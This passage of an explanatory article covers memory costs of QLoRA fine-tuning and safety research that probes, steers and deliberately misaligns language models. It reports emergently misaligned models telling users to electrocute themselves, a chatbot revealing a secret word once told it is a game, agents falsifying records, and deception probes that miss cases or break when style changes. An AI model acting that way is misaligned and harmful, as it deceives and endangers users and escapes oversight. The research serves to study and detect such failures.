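The small blocks have a cost, because each one needs a scaling constant. A 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantization reduces this by quantizing the constants too. The software takes them in groups of 256, subtracts their average and stores each in 8 bits, with a single 32-bit constant for the whole group. The extra storage per weight is then:

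8 ÷ 64 + 32 ÷ (64 × 256) = 0.127 bits

The total falls from 4.5 to 4.127 bits per weight, which saves 3 GB on a 65B model.

### Training an adapter through frozen 4-bit weights

GPUs do not multiply NF4 codes directly, so each weight matrix goes back to 16 bits whenever the model needs it. For each layer, training works like this:

1. The software recovers the scaling constants, converts the layer's weights to bfloat16 and multiplies them by the hidden states. It does not keep the 16-bit copy.
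2. It adds the output of the adapter, as in ordinary LoRA.
3. In the backward pass, it converts the weights again to pass the error signal back through them.
4. It computes gradients for the adapter's matrices A and B, and the optimizer updates these two. The 4-bit codes stay the same.

If g is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output and W̃ is the matrix of recovered weights, the gradient that the layer passes back is:

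W̃ᵀg + (α/r)AᵀBᵀg

The rounding does not interfere with training, because W̃ is constant and there is no need to calculate how changing a code would change the model's error. The adapter is also trained with the rounded weights in place, so it can make up for some of the rounding error.

During training, a batch with an unusually long text can briefly need more memory than the GPU has, which could stop the program after hours of work. To avoid this, QLoRA's paged optimizers let Nvidia's software move Adam's running averages to the computer's ordinary memory when the GPU runs out of room, and back when the optimizer needs them.

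Dettmers and colleagues did not measure in detail how much paging slows training, because the long texts that trigger it were rare in their data. With a 65B model on a 48 GB card and a batch size of 16, paged optimizers were as fast as ordinary ones.

### What fills a 48 GB card

At 4.127 bits per weight, a 65B model takes up 65 × 4.127 ÷ 8 = 33.5 GB. Most of the remaining 14.5 GB goes to the adapter. Dettmers and colleagues used rank 64 and put adapters on all the linear layers, which in LLaMA means four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices per layer. The 65B version has 80 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and feed-forward matrices of 8,192 by 22,016, so the number of trained weights is:

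64 × (4 × 16,384 + 3 × 30,208) × 80 = 800 million

This is 1.2% of the model, six times the 0.2% assumed earlier for a typical LoRA adapter. The table shows the estimated memory for training on one 512-token text with gradient checkpointing.

| Item | Memory |
|---|---|
| Frozen weights at 4.127 bits | 33.5 GB |
| Extra for an embedding table and output layer at 16 bits | 0.8 GB |
| Adapter weights at 16 bits | 1.6 GB |
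| Adapter gradients at 16 bits | 1.6 GB |
| Adam's two averages at 32 bits | 6.4 GB |
| Hidden states saved between layers | 0.7 GB |
| One large weight matrix converted to 16 bits | 0.4 GB |
| Total | 45.0 GB |

About 3 GB is left for temporary results and the software. The same calculation gives about 24 GB for the 33B model. This agrees with the QLoRA paper's memory appendix, where Dettmers and colleagues report that the 33B model does not quite fit on a 24 GB card and needs paged optimizers. They also warn that larger batches or longer texts can take considerably more memory.

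The table also shows that shrinking the adapter can save more memory than the QLoRA paper suggests. The paper considered a 7B model with a small adapter and counted only the adapter's weights. With rank 64 on a 65B model, the adapter, its gradients and the optimizer's running averages take 9.6 GB. Reducing the rank to 16 would free about 7 GB.

Dettmers and colleagues list 41 GB for their 65B chatbot, which is the memory for running the finished model, without the gradients and averages used in training. The frozen weights, the 16-bit parts and the adapter come to 35.9 GB. Stored keys and values probably account for most of the difference. They take 2.6 MB per token at 16 bits, or 5.4 GB for a full 2,048-token conversation, which would bring the total to 41.3 GB. For the 33B chatbot, the same calculation gives about 22 GB, and the paper lists 21 GB.

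This may not be the whole explanation, because the paper lists the 7B base model alone at 5,048 MB, about 1 GB more than its weights and embedding table should take up.

### How QLoRA compared with 16-bit fine-tuning

Dettmers and colleagues first compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning on T5 models, using a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. They scored the models with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer.

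| Method | T5 780M | T5 3B | T5 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16 bits | 48.0 | 54.3 | 62.0 |
| The same, repeated by the QLoRA group | 47.3 | 54.9 | – |
| LoRA, 16 bits | 47.1 | 55.4 | 60.7 |
| QLoRA with NF4 | 47.7 | 55.3 | 60.9 |

Up to 3B parameters, the methods differed about as much as two runs of full fine-tuning did. At 11B, both LoRA and QLoRA scored more than a point below full fine-tuning, but the group did not repeat that run, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is real. QLoRA matched 16-bit LoRA at every size, which suggests that 4-bit storage did not cause any gap.

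For larger models, the QLoRA paper compared the method only with 16-bit LoRA. The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of LLaMA on two datasets: Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, and FLAN v2, a collection of 1,836 language tasks. They then measured accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

| Frozen weights | 7B, FLAN v2 | 13B, FLAN v2 | 33B, FLAN v2 | 65B, FLAN v2 | Mean, both datasets |
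|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 45.6 | 50.6 | 60.5 | 62.5 | 53.0 |
| FP4, an ordinary 4-bit floating-point format | 44.0 | 50.0 | 58.5 | 63.3 | 52.2 |
| NF4 with double quantization | 44.5 | 50.7 | 59.2 | 63.9 | 53.1 |

On average, NF4 matched 16-bit precision, and FP4 scored almost a point lower. (The paper's eight NF4 scores actually average 53.0, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Single scores are less reliable. On FLAN v2, NF4 scored 1.3 points lower than 16-bit at 33B but 1.4 points higher at 65B, and there is no obvious reason why rounding should help the larger model.

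The test is also more informative for small models than large ones. Fine-tuning on FLAN v2 raised the 7B model's score from 35.1 to about 45, so a less effective method would probably have produced a noticeably lower score. The 65B model scored 63.4 before fine-tuning and between 61.8 and 63.9 afterwards, with NF4 or 16 bits. At that size, the comparison mainly shows that NF4 preserved the model's existing abilities.

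QLoRA needed adapters on all the linear layers to get good results. Dettmers and colleagues could not match full fine-tuning of the 7B LLaMA model on Alpaca when they adapted only the query and value matrices, as most of the original LoRA experiments had done. Once every linear layer had an adapter, ranks from 8 to 256 performed about the same. The team also tuned the learning rate and batch size for full fine-tuning, because the default settings had made it look worse than it was.

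None of these experiments compares QLoRA with full fine-tuning at 33B or 65B, the sizes for which QLoRA is best known. Dettmers and colleagues acknowledged this and explained that the comparison would have cost too much. The claim that QLoRA equals full fine-tuning at those sizes therefore depends on two other findings, that QLoRA matched 16-bit LoRA on MMLU and that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on much smaller models.

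### Guanaco

The group's best-known models are Guanaco, a family of chatbots fine-tuned from LLaMA with QLoRA. The data came from Open Assistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and ranked conversations in 35 languages. Dettmers and colleagues kept only the top-ranked replies, which left 9,209 examples. They trained the models to imitate these replies, without reinforcement learning.

Training the 65B version took 24 hours on one 48 GB GPU. The run covered 1,875 batches of 16 examples, or about three passes over the data, averaging 46 seconds per batch. Training the 33B version took less than 12 hours on a 24 GB consumer card. These figures are for single training runs. For the whole project, the group had access to the University of Washington's Hyak supercomputer.

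The paper's most quoted result is that Guanaco 65B reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 prompts. GPT-4 was given each chatbot's answer alongside ChatGPT's and scored both out of ten. The percentage is the chatbot's total score divided by ChatGPT's, and Guanaco 65B's result has a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 points either way. Guanaco 33B scored 97.8% and the older Vicuna 13B chatbot 94.9%, so their intervals overlap with that of the 65B model.

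GPT-4 also favoured whichever answer came first. Guanaco 65B scored 96.7% in one order and 101.9% in the other, and 99.3% is the average.

Because of these problems, Dettmers and colleagues preferred direct matches, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. They converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 65% of their matches.

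| Model | Human judges, 80 prompts | GPT-4 as judge, 80 prompts | GPT-4 as judge, 953 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco 33B | 1009 | 992 | 1002 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |

Human judges rated the 7B Guanaco almost as highly as the 65B version and well above ChatGPT. GPT-4 ranked the 7B model last of eight systems on the same prompts. GPT-4 also rated its own answers much higher than people did. On the larger set of 953 prompts from Open Assistant users, ChatGPT was slightly ahead of Guanaco 65B.

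The human judges also often disagreed with each other, especially when comparing two strong systems. The researchers disagreed among themselves when they compared Guanaco 65B with ChatGPT. They concluded that chatbot benchmarks of the time could not be trusted to measure performance accurately.

The ratings show that a model fine-tuned on one GPU could hold a conversation that many people liked, but they are weak evidence of whether Guanaco was as capable as ChatGPT. In the QLoRA paper's own examples, Guanaco gives a factorization of 1833 that is wrong in two ways, and the 65B model reveals a secret word when the user calls the conversation a game.

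The choice of training data mattered more than its quantity. The 65B model trained on FLAN v2 had the best MMLU score of the group's models, at 63.9, but reached only 48.4% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna prompts. Guanaco, trained on far fewer examples, scored slightly lower on MMLU, at 62.2, but did far better in conversation. A university group can collect and train on a few thousand good examples for much less money than several hundred thousand.

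### 70B models on smaller cards

Later users fitted slightly larger models onto smaller cards. A competition at NeurIPS 2023 gave entrants 24 hours to fine-tune a model on a single GPU, either a 24 GB RTX 4090 or a 40 GB A100. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of five fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on the A100 in 16 hours. One member worked at UNIST, a South Korean university, and the other four at the company CJ Corporation.

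At 4.127 bits per weight, a 70B model uses 36.1 GB, which leaves less than 4 GB on this card. Guanaco's rank-64 adapter would not have fit. Park and colleagues reduced the rank to 4, adapted only the attention matrices and the feed-forward output matrix, and stored Adam's averages in 8 bits. They processed one text of at most 1,024 tokens at a time and used Flash Attention 2, which computes attention with less memory traffic. Training used 39.56 GB.

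They reported performance comparable to that with adapters on all layers. Their training set had about 50,000 examples, so one pass in 16 hours averaged a little over one second per example.

A 70B model at 4 bits fits on two 24 GB cards but not on one. In March 2024 the private research lab Answer.AI released software for training a model split across two such cards, and described it in *You can now train a 70b language model at home* (2024). Tim Dettmers and two Hugging Face developers worked on it with the lab. Two second-hand 24 GB RTX 3090s would have cost $2,600 at the 2024 prices given earlier, compared with $4,800 for a 48 GB A6000.

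Answer.AI combined QLoRA with Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), a method from Meta that splits every layer, so that each card stores half of its weights. To compute a layer, the cards send each other the missing halves, process different texts with the complete layer and then delete the weights they received. Both cards therefore compute at the same time, whereas if each held half of the layers, one would sit idle while the other computed. The cards can fetch the next layer while computing the current one, so the copying need not add much time.

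Each card stores about 18 GB of a 70B model at 4.127 bits per weight. Answer.AI also used gradient checkpointing and offloading to leave enough memory for training.

Most of the work went into making existing software work together. FSDP did not copy the scaling constants along with the 4-bit weights, so the receiving GPU could not convert them. The loading software tried to put the whole model on one GPU before quantizing it, and the team had to make it load one layer at a time. Another bug requantized the weights whenever they returned from ordinary memory, which in effect turned the trained model into random numbers.

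Answer.AI argued that university researchers had little reason to combine existing tools, because journals and conferences rarely consider such work new enough to publish. Large companies already had bigger GPUs and did not need it.

The announcement is good evidence that two gaming cards could train a 70B model, but it contained no measurements of speed or model quality, and Answer.AI described the software as a preview. The team had also found that memory use in bitsandbytes grew faster than expected with longer texts, which limited the length of training examples.

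Hugging Face soon built the combination into its own tools. Its *PEFT documentation* explains how to fine-tune a 70B Llama model on two 24 GB GPUs. The example settings in its *Bitsandbytes documentation* follow Guanaco's, with rank 64, α = 16 and adapters on all the linear layers.

Storing a model in 4 bits frees memory that can also speed up research on smaller models. *PLoRA* (2025) presents software that trains several adapters at once on one frozen model, which suits experiments that compare many training sets or settings. With Qwen2.5-7B stored in 4 bits and rank-32 adapters, the software processed training data 4.72 times as fast as standard QLoRA, which trains one adapter at a time.

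## Safety experiments that read or steer a model's internal states, from 2022

QLoRA made training cheaper, but many safety experiments do not train the language model. Some only read its hidden states with probes, while others also change them and check whether the model's answers change. Much of this research concerns truth. A model can write something false even though its hidden states distinguish true statements from false ones, and a method that reads this difference could help people check answers they cannot verify themselves.

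### Probes, directions and steering

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state x by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p(x) = σ(wᵀx + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For a truth probe, p(x) is the probability that the statement is true. Logistic regression trains the probe by finding the weights w and the constant b that give the correct labels the highest probability. If each hidden state has 8,192 numbers, the probe has only 8,193 parameters, and a laptop can train it.

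The weights w also define a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers can find a direction without any training by subtracting the average hidden state of the false statements, μ⁻, from that of the true ones, μ⁺:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this difference-of-means direction to a hidden state during the computation, and the later layers continue with the changed vector:

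x ← x + αθ

Suppose each hidden state has just two numbers, and false statements average (1, 4) while true ones average (3, 5). The direction θ is the difference, (2, 1). When α is 1, a false statement at (1.5, 4) moves to (3.5, 5), among the true statements.

A probe with high accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. If steering along the direction changes the answers in the expected way, that is better evidence that the model uses the information.

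### What these experiments need

Reading and steering require only forward passes through a frozen model, so the memory needed is close to that for inference.

Storing the hidden states takes more planning. For one token in a model with 80 layers and 8,192 dimensions, at 16 bits per number, they take up:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.3 MB

Saving a model's internal states from every layer at only the last token of each statement takes 13 GB for 10,000 statements. Saving them at every token would take about 390 GB if each statement had 30 tokens. Many studies read just a few layers, and a single layer at the last token takes only 164 MB. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, describes probes for sabotage and deception that read six layers, spaced between 30% and 90% of the way through the model. At 164 MB per layer, six layers would take about 1 GB for 10,000 statements. Researchers can store all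 of this on disk instead of in GPU memory.

Steering adds one vector of 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB, for each layer that the researcher changes.

### Finding truth without labels

A supervised probe needs people to label statements as true or false, which will not work for questions that people cannot answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without labels at UC Berkeley and Peking University. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true:

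1. Write each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the hidden state of the last token in both versions.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word is there.
4. Train a linear probe to minimize the loss below, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities it gives to the two versions.

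loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term lowers the loss when one of the probabilities is small. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training data included nine of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

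More than half of the average gain came from one model, T5, whose accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. On RoBERTa, CCS did about two points worse than asking the model directly. CCS also does not show which of its two groups is the true one. The researchers proposed a way to work this out, but in their experiments they scored both possibilities and kept the better result.

They also put a series of absurd wrong answers in front of the questions. This hardly affected most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when the researchers asked it directly, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The hidden states seem to have still contained the right answers when the model gave wrong ones. However, putting correct answers there had a similar effect, so the prefix may have confused the model instead of leading it to imitate falsehoods. None of the tests involved a model that was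 trying to deceive anyone.

### Steering LLaMA towards true answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard used labelled data to steer the 7B LLaMA model. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The attention part of each layer is made up of units called heads, and the team trained a separate probe on each head's output. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best classified 83.3% of the answers correctly.

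The team then steered only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For every new token, they added ασθ to each head's output, where θ is the truthful direction, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along it, and α is 15. Because this term is constant, they could also write it into the model's weights, and the edited model would run as fast as the original.

The scores below are the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by always answering "I have no comment". Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

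| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 43.5 |
| LLaMA-7B with example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 51.4 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 74.0 |

For LLaMA-7B, putting example answers in the prompt worked better than steering, and combining the two added only about two points. The much larger gains for Alpaca and Vicuna are not directly comparable, because the researchers used about half of the questions to find the directions for those models, instead of 5%. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 scored the answers, and people who checked the scores found that they slightly overestimated truthfulness.

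Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Perplexity, calculated from the published losses, rose from 8.7 to 11.9 for LLaMA-7B and from 13.9 to 28.8 for Vicuna. But accuracy improved on three other question sets not used to find the directions, for example from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the score depended heavily on the type of direction. Difference-of-means directions raised it to 42.3, compared with 34.8 for the probes' own weights, 33.4 for CCS directions and 31.2 for random directions.

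### From truth to other concepts

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to many other concepts, including honesty, emotion and power-seeking. The team came from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and several other universities.

"Representation Engineering" (2023) found a direction for a concept by giving the model texts that contain different amounts of it and asking how much each one contained. For a behaviour such as honesty, it compared hidden states from prompts that call for the behaviour with those from prompts that do not. It then fitted a linear model to the recorded states, usually without labels. On TruthfulQA, this method was 18.1 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

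This made it easy for others to search for a direction for almost any concept they could describe in a prompt. Relying on prompts is also a weakness, because they may differ in other ways that the direction can pick up.

### What the 70B model showed

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks at Northeastern University and Tegmark at MIT tested whether such directions represent truth. Earlier probes had failed on basic variations, such as statements containing the word "not", so Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or reversed versions. They ran these through the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2.

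They first located the relevant hidden states by activation patching. They ran a prompt ending with a true statement about Toronto, copied its hidden states one at a time into a run on a false statement about Chicago, and measured how much the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". The states that mattered were at the city's name, the last word of the statement, the full stop after it, and the very end of the prompt. The 70B model was less consistent, storing the information at the full stop for the statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words.

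The three sizes differed most clearly on comparisons of numbers. In the 7B model, the hidden states grouped by surface features, such as whether the statement contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. A probe trained on one kind would therefore tend to label true statements of the other kind as false, and false ones as true. In the 70B model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

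Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth. Their probes transferred better in the larger models. In both the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

They then steered the models. Each prompt contained two labelled examples and a new statement about a Spanish word, and they measured D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements that they steered towards truth, the effect was:

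effect = (D for steered false − D for false) ÷ (D for true − D for false)

An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model treated the steered false statements like true ones. The table shows results for directions found from statements about cities and their negations.

| Type of direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
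| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Logistic regression can miss the direction that the model uses because it fits the best boundary between the two groups. If another feature overlaps with truth, the boundary tilts to reduce that feature's influence, which helps classification but makes the direction less useful for steering. For truth directions, difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons.

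The table also shows that the benefit of a larger model depends on the steering method. Logistic regression worked much better at 70B than at 13B, while difference of means worked almost equally well at both sizes. A researcher who had tried only logistic regression on the 13B model would have underestimated how well that model could be steered.

One control weakens the claim that these directions represent truth. Marks and Tegmark also found a direction using likely and unlikely text that contained no facts. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some datasets where the true statements were less likely than the false ones, so likelihood alone does not explain the truth probes. Yet steering the 13B model with the likelihood direction had an effect of 0.70 from false to true. This may be because likelihood and truth are closely correlated in the statements about Spanish words.

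### Since 2025

Later researchers have studied why truth directions arise and how far they generalize. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), at New York University and the Flatiron Institute, gave one possible explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a tiny one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorized individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false along a line, because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict what came next. They also found signs of this pattern in pretrained language models.

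In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea of a single direction for truth. They found that the directions for different tasks were at right angles, so a probe for one task would be of little use on another. This conflicts with the suggestion by Burns and colleagues that models may have one representation of truth for all tasks. It does not directly contradict Marks and Tegmark, who studied simple factual statements and explicitly excluded the correctness of answers to questions.

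Other researchers have moved from studying false statements to studying deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench*, published in July 2026, still used logistic regression and difference of means as baselines for more complex probes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested models with 4B and 27B parameters at the company LexisNexis. Deception probes often have an AUROC above 0.96, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Kumar found that the probes became unreliable when the style of the text changed.

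With ordinary training data, the probes also seemed to get worse as the model got larger. This difference disappeared when Kumar added more writing styles to the training data, and the average AUROC on new styles was about 0.98 at both sizes. A narrow training set can therefore create a difference that has little to do with size, which is a concern for any comparison of model sizes, including the one by Marks and Tegmark.

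Even a probe with an excellent AUROC may not be good enough for monitoring. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents using tools under pressure. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, whose weights are closed, so the researchers replayed the records through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its hidden states at one layer. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the records with falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%.

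In 10,000 neutral turns, the 2% threshold would produce about 200 false alarms. The replay method also limits the probe, which measures how a different model represents the text Gemini wrote. The probe may detect deceptive text, but it cannot show what was happening inside Gemini.

### Which of these studies needed memory-saving methods

The table lists the largest model from each study whose model sizes are clear enough to calculate the memory needed. For Burns and colleagues, T5 is assumed to be the largest version.

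| Study | Affiliation | Largest model | Weights at 16 bits | Smallest single card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | UC Berkeley, Peking University | 11B | 22 GB | 24 GB, with little room |
| Li and colleagues | Harvard | 7B | 14 GB | 24 GB |
| Marks and Tegmark | Northeastern, MIT | 70B | 140 GB | none |
| Kumar | LexisNexis | 27B | 54 GB | 80 GB |

The first two studies did not need quantization or shared hosting. Burns and colleagues do not say which GPUs or precision they used, but the 11B version of T5 takes about 44 GB even at 32 bits, so it fits on a 48 GB card. Li and colleagues probably had more hardware than their method required, because they also fine-tuned all the parameters of LLaMA-7B for comparison. At 12 bytes per parameter, that takes about 84 GB, six times as much memory as the steering experiments. *honest llama*, an unofficial copy of their code's instructions,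 loads a later, edited Llama 2 7B at 16 bits.

The 13B model that Marks and Tegmark studied fits on a 48 GB card at 16 bits, but their paper does not specify which GPUs or precision they used. The instructions for their code, *geometry of truth*, have users store the model's weights on their own machine, and the example command runs the 13B model on one GPU. The instructions do not mention quantization or a shared host.

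Only the 70B experiments were too large for a single card at 16 bits. Two 80 GB A100s, which together cost about $38,000 in 2024, could hold the model at that precision. With 8-bit weights it would just fit on one A100, and with 4-bit weights it would fit on a $4,800 A6000.

Offloading would also have worked, even for the steering, because the model did not have to write long answers. Reading the datasets' 45,000 or so factual statements would take about 75 minutes, assuming 15 tokens each and the 152 tokens per second that Borzunov and colleagues measured when offloading the much larger BLOOM. The computer would need more than 140 GB of ordinary memory.

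So there is no evidence that any of these four studies depended on quantization, Petals or NDIF. Quantization could have made the 70B experiments much cheaper to repeat, as long as rounding the weights does not distort the hidden states too much.

Some researchers get computing power from outside a university. AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in AI safety, supplied the computing power for *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026).

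Shared hosting matters more for models above 70 billion parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues considered models up to that size manageable for labs with 80 GB GPUs, but described larger ones as a leap in technical complexity. A 530-billion-parameter model needs about 1 TB of GPU memory at 16 bits, spread over several machines, and the researcher has to make the probing code work across all of them.

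## Safety experiments that fine-tune the model, from 2023

Researchers can probe a model as its developer released it. But to learn how training produces a flaw, or whether an inspection would find one, they need a model they know is flawed, and they usually have to make it themselves. They call this a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed with a known mutation.

An experiment also needs controls trained on harmless data in the same format. Otherwise, the format or the further training itself could explain why a model misbehaves. Researchers repeat runs with different random seeds, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples, so a study of several models and datasets soon needs dozens of training runs.

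Full fine-tuning of a 32B model takes 384 GB of memory at 12 bytes per parameter, while LoRA at 16 bits takes little more than the 64 GB needed to store the weights. LoRA also suits these experiments because all the fine-tuned variants share one frozen base model, so any difference between two of them must lie in their adapters.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The examples never mention the flaw. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some told users to electrocute themselves or called for the end of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). "Emergent misalignment" refers to this spread from a narrow task to general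 behaviour.

To measure misalignment, the researchers asked each model eight open questions, such as what it would wish for. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment (agreement with human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded nonsensical answers.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) lists the original rates of misaligned answers as about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1, and only 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The gap does not show that open models resist the effect, because the training methods also differed. Outsiders can fine-tune GPT-4o only through OpenAI's own service. The Qwen result mattered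 because other researchers could repeat it and look inside the model.

Betley and colleagues trained the Qwen model with rank-stabilized LoRA, at rank 32, on all the linear layers. This variant of LoRA multiplies the update BA by α/√r instead of α/r. With rank 32 and α = 64, a common choice in later studies, the factor is 11.3 instead of 2.

Models in two control experiments did not become broadly misaligned. One control trained them on secure code. The other trained them on insecure code, but the user's request gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as testing a security scanner. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, points out that the second control used the same assistant answers as the original data, so the insecure code cannot explain the effect by itself. It must also matter that the assistant gave insecure code to a user who had not asked for it.

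Drake and Eberstadt, at the University of Oxford, repeated the Qwen experiment and found misalignment in 6.6% of coherent answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 10.1%. They then fine-tuned the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA, and insecure code produced 3.3 percentage points more misalignment than secure code, with an interval from 0.8 to 6.3. These rates are low, but the secure-code control makes it unlikely that the misaligned answers are ordinary errors.

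*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice in eight fields other than code, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

### Two explanations

Giordani, at Princeton, argued that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes a model's earlier safety training, so the model returns to how it behaved before it was trained to be helpful and harmless. He compared three versions of the 32B Qwen programming model: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions safely, and the misaligned version. The base and misaligned versions assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer about killing people, while the safety-trained version assigned it a much lower probability.

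Drake and Eberstadt tested this by measuring how fine-tuning moved the model's average hidden states. They used the cosine to compare this movement with two directions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The first direction runs from the base model to the safety-trained one. Every model they fine-tuned from the safety-trained version moved back along it by a similar amount, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, whether the code was secure or insecure.

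The second direction runs from aligned answers to misaligned ones. LoRA on insecure code moved the model along it, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.15, but LoRA on secure code did not. The secure-code models had moved just as far back towards the base model without misbehaving, so erosion alone cannot explain why the insecure-code models misbehaved. Drake and Eberstadt concluded that training strengthens a misaligned "persona" already present in the model. However, the cosines for this second direction are small, and all the evidence comes from one model family.

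### Rank-1 adapters

The first model organisms were inconvenient to study because they needed a 32B model, misbehaved rarely, and used rank-32 adapters on every linear layer, which changed many parts of the model at once. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on three sets of harmful advice, about medicine, personal finance and extreme sports, instead of code. They also showed that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause misalignment.

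A rank-1 adapter for an 8192 by 8192 matrix has two vectors, with 16,384 weights in total. Researchers can save both vectors every few training steps and track how their directions change. Turner and colleagues described a sharp transition during training, when the adapter's direction changed quickly and misalignment appeared.

The choice of data is especially important for labs that cannot run a 32B model. Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of different ranks on the original insecure code and counted the misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-32B:

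| Rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The smallest adapter caused the most misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that it has too little capacity to learn the coding task separately, so training relies on a general tendency the model already has. With the 7B and 14B versions, the misalignment rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. A lab limited to these sizes would have seen almost no misalignment from training on insecure code, but training on the harmful advice does cause it in these models.

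### What a grid of short runs can show

Short training runs let researchers vary the data systematically. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Each of the 12 combinations had 4,100 training prompts, each with a harmful and a safe answer. The models were OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

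They trained rank-32 adapters at 16 bits, without quantization. Each run used one GPU of the H100 or H200 class and took 20 to 75 minutes, depending on the size of the model. For a grid of 50 runs, the total is:

50 × 20 ÷ 60 = 17 GPU-hours

50 × 75 ÷ 60 = 63 GPU-hours

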